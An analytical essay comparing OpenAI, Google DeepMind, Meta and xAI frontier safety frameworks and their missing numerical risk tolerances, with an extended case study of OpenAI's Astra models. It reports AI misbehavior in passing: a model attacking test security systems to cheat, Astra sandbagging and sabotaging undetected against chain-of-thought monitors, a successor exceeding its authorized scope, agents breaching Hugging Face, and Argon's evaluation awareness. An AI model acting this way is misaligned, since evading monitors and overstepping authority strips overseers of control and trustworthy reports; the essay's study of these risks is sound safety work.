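OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company closely tracks an AI capability only if the capability could lead to severe harm and meets four other criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to the harm. OpenAI must have, or be able to build, capability tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Existing tools, such as those available in 2021, must not already let people cause the harm in the same way. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

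Three categories meet these criteria: biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI studies five others as "research categories", either because it cannot yet measure them rigorously or because they would cause harm only indirectly. These research categories include helping to make nuclear weapons and undermining a model's safeguards. Version 1 also covered persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in version 2 because persuasion did not fit the criteria, and now handles it through other policies.

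The criterion about tests nearly implies that a capability can stand for a level of risk. But the likelihood of a harm also depends on how many people attempt it, as in the earlier worked example, and tests of a model cannot measure that.

### High and Critical

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

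| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | It gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice | It finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
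| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | It fully automates AI research |

Before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. It must also have security controls that protect the model from theft during development. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI needs safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before using it on a large scale inside the company. A model that is High in self-improvement requires only the security controls.

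At Critical, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not it plans a release. Version 2 describes detailed safeguards only for High models, so in all three categories OpenAI must "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This default is strict, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard itself.

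One sign of Critical self-improvement is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the example of taking 4 weeks to make an advance like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires only a doubling of the pace, though the two companies measure progress differently.

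Version 1 instead had one threshold for deployment and another for further training, a feature Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes testing versions of the model with and without safeguards at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. The post also expresses hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the finished version.

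In version 2, OpenAI calls it "flawed" to repeat capability tests on a model with safeguards, and replaces those tests with a separate assessment of each safeguard. The change seems right, because a low score may only show that the model refused the test's questions, and a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals.

### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

The framework depends on the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which OpenAI does not define. Suppose its staff estimate that a model with High capability would, without safeguards, add a 1 in 100 chance per year of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people. The planned safeguards would remove 95% of that risk, leaving a 1 in 2,000 chance, or an expected 5 deaths a year. One reviewer might consider the risk sufficiently minimized because the safeguards removed nearly all of it. Another might object that 1 in 2,000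 is far too high for an attack of that size. Both would be using the phrase correctly, since it could refer to the size of the reduction or to the risk that remains.

Version 2 requires staff to choose, for each safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" it has to meet. A risk tolerance could be used to set these thresholds. If OpenAI tolerated a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 in the example, the safeguards together would have to remove 99.9% of the risk, and staff could work out what each one had to achieve. Without a tolerance, staff can still choose thresholds, but they have no particular reason to prefer 99.9% to 95%.

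Other passages describe likelihood only in words. High biological capability could lead to a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with known agents. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may recommend changes to keep residual risks at "acceptable levels", a term that version 2 does not define either.

Another problem is that the severity threshold for economic damage is very high. It is set at hundreds of billions of dollars, at least 200 times the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. A cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage and killed nobody would not count as severe. OpenAI says that a high threshold directs attention to the worst risks, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Its staff don't seem to apply the threshold strictly. One of the catastrophic scenarios they used for Astra was an intrusion into international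 financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences", which could fall far below the threshold.

### Rivals without safeguards

OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The reduction must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

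OpenAI could meet the first condition even if reducing its safeguards made its own model much more dangerous. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 1% yearly chance of a severe attack. If OpenAI's similar model were the only one available, it would create a 0.01% chance with full safeguards and a 0.5% chance with reduced ones. Because most attackers could already use the rival's model, reducing the safeguards might raise the overall chance only from 1.01% to 1.05%. OpenAI could reasonably say that this increase is not meaningful, even though its model would be fifty times as dangerous if the rival's did not exist.

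The condition about staying ahead of the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still allows OpenAI's safeguards to fall to just above the worst developer's level, however low that is. OpenAI's clause also doesn't require board approval in advance, whereas Anthropic needs its board and its trust to approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk.

Rivals can influence a decision even without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. Version 2 does not require OpenAI to acknowledge that judgment publicly, so outsiders might not know how much a rival's model influenced it.

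### Classifying GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. None of its earlier models had exceeded High in cybersecurity.

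On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. The strongest evidence came from tests in which experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools but no advice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to find previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turn them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

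The outside evidence was more mixed. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One definition of Critical requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a strict reading could have placed Astra at High. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. Version 2 allows this because a classification reflects "holistic judgment" as well as test scores, but another company could use the same discretion to stay below a threshold.

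Interpreting scores on OpenAI's biology tests takes considerable judgment. In one test for Critical capability, a model predicts how small changes to a protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40, below a preliminary cutoff of 0.60 that OpenAI based on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI says such cutoffs are difficult to set. It also retired an older test after finding that some interim versions of its models had worked out part of the answer from a variable's name. The cutoffs are estimates of what level of ability would be worrying, and OpenAI does not derive them from the likelihood of an attack.

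The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure in cybersecurity but points out that OpenAI both set the Critical threshold and assessed the model against it. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether another developer's highest level means the same thing. A risk tolerance that each company set for itself would have the same problem, but limits stated in deaths or dollars per year could at least be compared.

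### The halt that version 2 called for

OpenAI slowed its work considerably in the summer of 2026, but it did not stop developing Astra altogether.

| Version 2 at Critical | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add safeguards during development once it forecasts that a model will reach Critical | Tightened security and monitoring from August 7, and paused work that did not comply |
| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard | Continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and restarted its largest training run on August 28 |
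| Sufficiently minimize the risk before release | Declared on September 1 that Astra's safeguards did so, and began the release on September 3 |
| Expect to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Promised a revision on August 18, but still used version 2's definitions in September |

Whether OpenAI broke the rule about halting depends on when the rule began to apply. In August, OpenAI knew only that Astra might be Critical. By the time it confirmed this, it had new safeguards in place and could argue that these were the required standard. On a stricter reading, a company that cannot rule out Critical capability should act as if the model has it, so development should have stopped on August 7 and not resumed until the standard was complete. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described security requirements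 that the company had "defined and started implementing".

The first reading is defensible, but it exposes a weakness in the rule. OpenAI wrote its standard for Critical models in the same weeks that it was assessing one, with a release pending. NIST's Map 1.5 seems intended to prevent this. OpenAI could reply that nobody in April 2025 could have listed the right safeguards for a model like Astra, and that is probably true. But the company could still have set a limit on the yearly chance of severe harm it would accept, then chosen safeguards once it knew more about the model.

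OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back a larger run for future versions of Astra until August 28. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as the halt in version 2 was meant to do for a whole model.

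### The risk that remained at release

OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could initially use it for advanced cybersecurity work, but OpenAI planned to extend this access to more people who defend computer systems. The company acknowledged that the restrictions would also block some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

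Restricting access lowers the added risk, as in the earlier worked example, so even a Critical model could pose an acceptable risk. But it is hard to judge how well the safeguards keep attackers out.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The real figure could be much lower, because the test requests were deliberately difficult and other safeguards, such as automatic filters and account bans, would catch some attackers. It could also be higher, because an attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it and share it.

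The evidence on Astra's own conduct was encouraging but incomplete. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never tried it. On September 9, the company added to the system card that having no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

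Astra was also a step backward for OpenAI's monitoring, which relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stresses that these results came mostly from tests with this instruction.

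From this evidence, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In its September 1 post, OpenAI bases this claim on the safeguards and does not appeal to rivals' models. The conclusion may be correct, but it doesn't follow from the published evidence, because that evidence consists of refusal rates and test results while the conclusion is about the risk of thousands of deaths. To connect them, OpenAI would need to estimate how often attackers would get past the safeguards and what damage they would do, and then compare that estimate with a limit.

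### GPT-6.1 Astra and the model's conduct

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to a Reuters report that cites the Wall Street Journal. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

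A capability threshold cannot explain why OpenAI released one model and held back the other. GPT-6 Astra was already Critical in cybersecurity, and its successor was presumably at least as capable, so both probably met that threshold. The models seem to have differed in how they tended to behave, which a capability threshold does not measure.

Version 2 can accommodate such a decision, but through its rules on safeguards. A company can argue that a capable model is safe by showing that it consistently follows instructions and that those instructions rule out severe harm. If the model keeps exceeding its authority, the company can no longer make that argument and has to rely on monitoring and restricted access. The shelving therefore looks like a judgment that the residual risk was too high, which is the kind of judgment a risk tolerance is meant to guide.

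OpenAI has not published the rate of misbehavior that would rule out a release. It reported that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the first Astra model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison gives no absolute limit, and half of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate could still be too high.

A limit on conduct would be hard to verify, though. Even if a model had completed 54,000 tasks without a serious violation, OpenAI could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 1 in 18,000. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean as many as 55 serious violations daily. To support a limit of one in a million, OpenAI would need about 3 million tasks with no violations, and the tasks would have to resemble real use closely enough that the model did not behave better because it recognized a test.

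### The promised rewrite

The two main reasons OpenAI gave in August for going beyond version 2 were the evidence that Astra might be Critical and a July test in which its agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was already rewriting the framework and that it stressed its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

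The incident is a good reason to reconsider where the thresholds are. The agents that caused the breach ran on models below the Critical level, since Astra, the first model OpenAI classed as Critical, was not involved. Version 2 reserves its strictest development rules for Critical models. The breach fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, but it showed that a model could act outside its developer's control during testing before it reached the threshold at which those rules apply.

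As of late November 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework, but its later posts give some indication of its direction. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now and says it is working on a framework to codify these practices.

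By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This covers more of a model's development than version 2 does and gives conduct a larger role. But "sufficient", like "sufficiently minimize", does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A British nuclear operator can argue in its safety case that the risk of death to a member of the public is below a published limit. An AI developer without such a limit can present equally good evidence, but it remains unclear how low a risk that evidence has to show.

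OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on the company's legal duties, notes that it and the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### The five questions

Version 2 specifies the harm it covers better than Anthropic's policy does, because it defines severe harm with approximate numbers that apply in every category. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for that harm. OpenAI measures capability with refusals largely switched off, to approximate what a skilled attacker could get from the model, and then decides on a release by assessing the risk that remains with safeguards in place. NIST's Measure 2.6 also uses residual risk, but compares it with a risk tolerance, which the framework doesn't set.

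The baseline varies within the framework. OpenAI compares High biological capability with the tools available in 2021, and self-improvement with its own researchers or rate of progress in 2024. These baselines are fixed, like Anthropic's for novel weapons. But OpenAI takes rivals' current models into account when it judges its safeguards, so the baseline can rise when the company decides whether to go ahead. A model could count as High because it is far more useful than the tools of 2021, and then need weaker safeguards because a competitor had released something similar.

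Version 2 is unusually explicit about who decides. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints the group's members, can decide without the group, and makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. For Astra, the group made its recommendation and leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

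In a September post, OpenAI wrote that whether to proceed with fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks, as reported in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But Version 2 has no such requirement, even for a model that fully automates AI research.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will have access to some internal models, training data and monitoring systems, and OpenAI expects them to publish reports. Their findings could make OpenAI's estimates of residual risk more credible, but its leadership still decides whether to accept that risk. Under version 2 of the framework, a chief executive could accept a 1 in 1,000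 yearly chance of severe harm or insist on 1 in a million, and either choice would comply as long as the company judged the risk sufficiently minimized.

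## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

To decide when a model is too dangerous, Google DeepMind defines levels of ability, Meta starts from catastrophes it wants to prevent, and xAI used to publish limits on test scores. All three issued new versions of their frameworks between April and June 2026, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored such frameworks on 65 criteria, covers only earlier versions. Google DeepMind added rules for accepting the risk of misaligned AI, Meta replaced "Stop" at its highest threshold with "Develop with Mitigations", and xAI removed its numerical limits.

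### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) relies mainly on capability thresholds that the company calls critical capability levels. The company sets each level by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities a model would need. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research.

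The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is called "CBRN uplift level 1". A model reaches this level if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" in a set of reference scenarios enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline is a world without generative AI, so the level does not rise when rivals release better models.

Expected harm combines likelihood and size, so this definition is closer to a level of risk than most capability thresholds are. But the framework gives no figure for severe harm, and "severe scale" could describe either the attack or the expected harm. If a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, it has reached the level under the first reading but probably not under the second, because the expected harm is 10 deaths a year.

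Google DeepMind looks for these abilities with "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If they find the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when a test has proved too easy, but it also lets the company adjust its warning after seeing the result.

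Version 3.1 adds a lower tier, tracked capability levels, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. It includes one level for weapons and one for misalignment, but none for cyberattacks. A model just below the critical level for cyberattacks therefore needs no special safeguards under the framework, even if it helps with much ordinary crime. This gap could be large, because most of the extra cybercrime damage that Anterola and colleagues estimated came from common fraud and simple malware. Google does, however, have other safety policies for lesser harms.

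### How Google DeepMind accepts a risk

If tests show that a model has reached none of these levels, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable for both development and release. In this case, a capability threshold works as a risk tolerance, because a model below it is accepted without further judgment. The company reasons that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. That reasoning holds only if the tests find the abilities a model has and the company has identified the important paths to harm.

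When a model exceeds a misuse level, Google DeepMind must judge whether safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level" before releasing it externally. The company considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do. This rule has almost everything a risk tolerance needs, but it does not define "acceptable".

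Because Google DeepMind's framework compares a model with other models, as OpenAI's does, the baseline can rise after Google DeepMind rates a model and before it decides to release it. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge when it reduces its required safeguards because of a rival's model, but Google DeepMind's framework has no such condition.

The rules on theft are more informative about what risk the company will accept. For its misuse levels, Google DeepMind recommends security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recognizes that a state might want to steal a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but thinks stronger security would probably sacrifice too much innovation, given that defenders can also use AI and society can adapt. The framework therefore shows which theft risk the company accepts and why, but gives no comparable explanation of how much misuse the company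 would accept after a release.

It also lets the company treat less than the recommended security as adequate if others apply the same level of security to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the model's weights outweigh the risks. Because the test for misuse safeguards applies only to external releases, a model that reaches a misuse level can remain in development and internal use as long as its security is adequate.

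Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. It wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement but criticizes its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgment. Under the framework, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether a risk is acceptable, but the framework doesn't specify who belongs to it.

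### The new rules on misalignment

Until April 2026, Google DeepMind treated misalignment as an exploratory area. Version 3.1 introduced a process for accepting this risk, but the changelog does not explain why the company had waited. Most likely, the evidence was too weak to support firm criteria. The company can count how often a model refuses a dangerous request, but establishing what a model would do if it had an opportunity to escape control is much harder.

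The tracked level for misalignment concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can discover enough about its surroundings, and get around basic oversight well enough, that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. The company can then accept the risk by judging either that safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level or that the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. It must make one of these judgments before an external release or a high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research, but not before further development.

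The second route is weak for the models it covers. Evidence about a model's tendencies comes largely from its behavior in tests, and a model with enough situational awareness to reach this level may recognize that it is being tested. Good behavior in tests would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. "Very unlikely", like "acceptable", also has no numerical definition.

This is a practical problem for Google's newest frontier model, Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses Argon against the critical and tracked levels. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz notes that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several thresholds. He also reports that Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier models, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. Argon can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when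 it has a reason to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Version 3.1 gives this kind of monitoring as an example of a safeguard for risky internal use.

Mowshowitz considers Argon relatively well aligned by everyday measures and does not think it raises major alarms, but he complains that he often could not tell what the reported scores meant. A published limit on residual risk would give readers something to compare the scores with, though it would not remove the uncertainty about Argon's tendencies.

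### Meta's path from outcome to decision

Meta renamed and rewrote its framework in April 2026. Version 2 of the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with catastrophic outcomes, describes threat scenarios that could lead to them, and then identifies the abilities a model would need in order to contribute to them. An outcome qualifies only if it is plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning people could not cause it in the same way with existing tools other than general-purpose AI.

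Meta's first cybersecurity outcome is an attack that AI makes substantially easier or cheaper and that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the matching scenario, an AI system helps someone break into an organization with typical security for its kind, move through its network, and steal its most important data or hold it for ransom. Abilities that would enable this include planning a whole intrusion without setting off alarms, writing malware that avoids common detection tools, and mapping a complex network faster than a professional could.

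Meta first tests a model on simple hacking exercises, each with one target and few defenses. The model gets ten attempts at each exercise. If it solves fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category, Meta rates its risk "moderate or lower" and may release it. Allowing ten attempts makes this threshold stricter than it looks, because a model that succeeded in only about 13% of single attempts would reach 75% over ten if all the exercises were equally hard.

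A model that reaches 75% in any category receives a provisional "high" rating, and Meta will not release it until it has undergone harder tests. In one example, the rating becomes final if the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish, in at least one of ten attempts, without triggering any alerts. Meta may then release the model only with safeguards that reduce its risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model. The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk decides whether to approve the release, request more tests or require more safeguards.

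Meta's approach is closer to a statement of risk than a list of abilities is, because Meta has to explain what harm it fears and how a model could help cause it. Outside experts can object that a scenario is unrealistic or that Meta has overlooked an easier route to the harm. Meta also takes into account obstacles outside the model, such as the cost of an attack or the need for restricted materials and laboratories.

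The method still leaves out likelihood. Meta rates a model "high" if it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. Suppose a model could be a material factor in two equally deadly attacks, one that criminals attempt every month and another they attempt once in fifty years. It would get the same rating for both, although the first attack creates far more risk. Meta also does not say how many casualties are "large-scale" or how much financial loss is "significant".

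Meta's baseline is also inconsistent. Meta chooses outcomes by comparing AI with tools that do not include general-purpose AI. But it defines uplift studies, which it may use to judge how much a model helps, as comparisons with a group that can use existing resources, such as other AI models. A model that adds little to its predecessors could therefore seem harmless in a study even if it would make an attack much easier than it was before general-purpose AI.

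### The standard of a moderate model

Meta offers a kind of tolerance, stated as a comparison. A dangerous model with safeguards must be no riskier than a model that was never dangerous enough to need them. Google DeepMind hints at a similar standard in its glossary, where it says that the critical and tracked levels determine how much residual risk is acceptable.

Suppose a biological attack succeeds in 1% of attempts without AI, 1.5% with a model just below Meta's "high" threshold, and 6% with a stronger model that has no safeguards. To meet the standard, safeguards would have to cut the stronger model's contribution from 5 percentage points to 0.5, a 90% reduction. Staff could test this by giving one group of participants the weaker model and another the stronger model with its safeguards.

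Meta's published test limits do not appear to come from such a calculation. Its illustrative release criteria include safe responses to at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around the safeguards. If a model's help declined in proportion to the questions it refused, a 40% refusal rate would leave 3 of the 5 percentage points, six times what the standard allows in this example. Meta says it may raise these limits and requires strong further evidence before release, so a model would not pass on this score alone. But the score cannot show that a capable model has become as safe as a moderate one.

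The standard also does not specify how risky a model rated moderate is. That risk depends partly on how many attacks people attempt, which Meta's rating does not account for.

### What Meta changed at its highest threshold

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as "more rigorous", and it is more rigorous about when its rules apply. Under the 2025 version, a model generally had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario to cross a high or critical threshold, so Meta could argue that an attacker had other means. Now the model only has to contribute substantially. Meta also added loss of control as a risk and promises to publish a report on each frontier model release, closed or open.

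Meta's measures for high and critical ratings have become more permissive. The measure for a high rating was "Do not release" in 2025 and is now "Deploy with mitigations". The measure for a critical rating has changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". At the critical threshold, Meta may continue development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase the framework does not define.

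It is now harder to predict whether Meta will go ahead when a model crosses a threshold. This is defensible if the company can measure how well its safeguards work, because a rule to halt at the threshold would block a model that safeguards had made safe. But the threshold no longer limits risk by itself, and the limit now depends on how Meta assesses the residual risk.

### xAI's numbers and their removal

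xAI seemed closest to publishing a numerical risk tolerance. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) singled out requests to its models that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of a catastrophe. An event counted as one if weapons of mass destruction, or a cyberterrorist attack on critical infrastructure, killed more than a hundred people or did over $1 billion of damage. xAI also set two limits on test scores, which it called "risk acceptance criteria".

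The first limit used an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. The second used MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers under pressure to lie. The model's rate of dishonest answers had to be below 50%. xAI listed several other benchmarks on virology, laboratory protocols and hacking but set no limits for them.

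On December 30, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept both limits and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. The harm level became death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. xAI also wrote that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark, for example if the model helped trusted defenders more than attackers. A company could reasonably make that exception, but it means that even the published limits might not be final.

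xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, no longer contains any of these numbers. It has no death toll, dollar figure, named benchmark or maximum score, and xAI does not explain in it why it removed them. SpaceX had acquired xAI by the time the framework took effect, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*, and the company now operates as SpaceXSI, according to its *Terms of Service* (2026).

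The removal matters most for cyberattacks. In 2025, xAI relied on its models' basic refusals because outside testers had found the models worse at hacking than a human professional. In the 2026 version, xAI acknowledges that frontier models can already give attackers "meaningful uplift". It adds safeguards, including special training and monitoring, but does not state a level of ability or risk at which it would withhold a model.

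However, the process described in the new version is closer to NIST's. xAI says it estimates the probability and severity of each risk, applies acceptance criteria with a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is broadly the comparison that Measure 2.6 calls for. Under Map 1.5, an organization should determine and document its risk tolerance but need not publish it, so xAI could satisfy both subcategories with an internal document. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI has such a document or whether the tolerance it sets is strict.

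### Why a test limit is not a tolerance

xAI's 2025 figures were precise, but none of them limited the probability of harm. The death toll and dollar amount described which events xAI was worried about. Its only indication of how likely such an event could be was the word "non-trivial", which applied to individual requests, not to the release of a model. The test limits applied to a model's responses to a fixed set of questions.

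To estimate risk from a test score, a company also needs to know how often people ask dangerous questions and what they can do with the answers. Suppose people with harmful intentions ask a model 10,000 restricted questions a month. The model answers 4%, or 400, and 1 in 1,000 of those answers gives someone a crucial step they could not have found elsewhere. The model would then provide such a step 0.4 times a month, or about five times a year.

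The company then releases a better model that also answers 4% of restricted questions, so it is still within xAI's old limit of 5%. But more people use this model, and they now ask 50,000 such questions a month, of which it answers 2,000. Its answers are also more accurate, and 1 in 200 supplies a crucial step. That makes 10 dangerous answers a month, 25 times as many as before, even though the test score has not changed.

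A score can also overstate a model's risk. An older model might answer 10% of the restricted questions and fail the test, even though its answers are too vague or inaccurate to help anyone. The percentage also doesn't show which questions a model answered. On a test of 200 restricted questions, xAI's limit allowed nine answers, and nine explanations of general theory would matter much less than nine working instructions for growing a pathogen.

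The limit on dishonesty is even harder to relate to a catastrophe. A model could lie in 49% of the test cases and pass, and xAI did not explain why loss of control would become too likely at 50%. Meta has the same problem. It also uses MASK, with an illustrative minimum score of 40% for models that have reached certain abilities. Lying under pressure in a test might indicate a tendency to deceive people in high-stakes situations, but neither company has published an estimate of how often one leads to the other.

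Test limits are still useful because they are easy to check, they can show that a safeguard has weakened, and a company can't easily reinterpret 5% after seeing the results. But a test limit would represent a risk tolerance only if the company derived it from a limit on harm and revised it when the number of users, the model's abilities or the attackers' methods changed.

### The five questions put to all three

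| Question | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Meta (April 2026) | xAI (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | "Severe" or "significant" harm in several areas, without figures | Specific outcomes and scenarios, with a scale only in words | Four areas of risk, without the figures it published in 2025 |
| How likely is too likely? | An increase in likelihood above "an acceptable level", undefined | No likelihood; asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" | Criteria exist, according to xAI, but are unpublished |
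| Before or after safeguards? | Capability levels before; acceptance after | Ratings before; afterwards, no riskier than a "moderate or lower" model | After |
| Against what baseline? | No generative AI for misuse levels; rivals' models also count when accepting a risk | No general-purpose AI when choosing outcomes; existing AI models in uplift studies | None stated |
| What decision follows, and who may waive it? | No external release until an unnamed governance body accepts the risk; no rule on waivers | Safeguards before release, or before further development at the critical threshold; two named officers decide | No development or release unless xAI finds the risk acceptable; no named decision-maker |

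Google DeepMind (2025) wants to address risks in proportion to their severity, and says it sharpened its critical capability levels to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment. This explains why the company sorts models by capability, but it doesn't determine how much risk should remain after the company applies the right safeguards.

Meta's reason is that catastrophic outcomes are more stable than the abilities of any particular model. This seems right, since a test of hacking skill may be obsolete within a year, while an attack that kills many people will be just as unacceptable then. The same reasoning supports adding a maximum acceptable likelihood for each outcome. Meta could keep those limits while replacing its tests and revising its estimates of what attackers can do.

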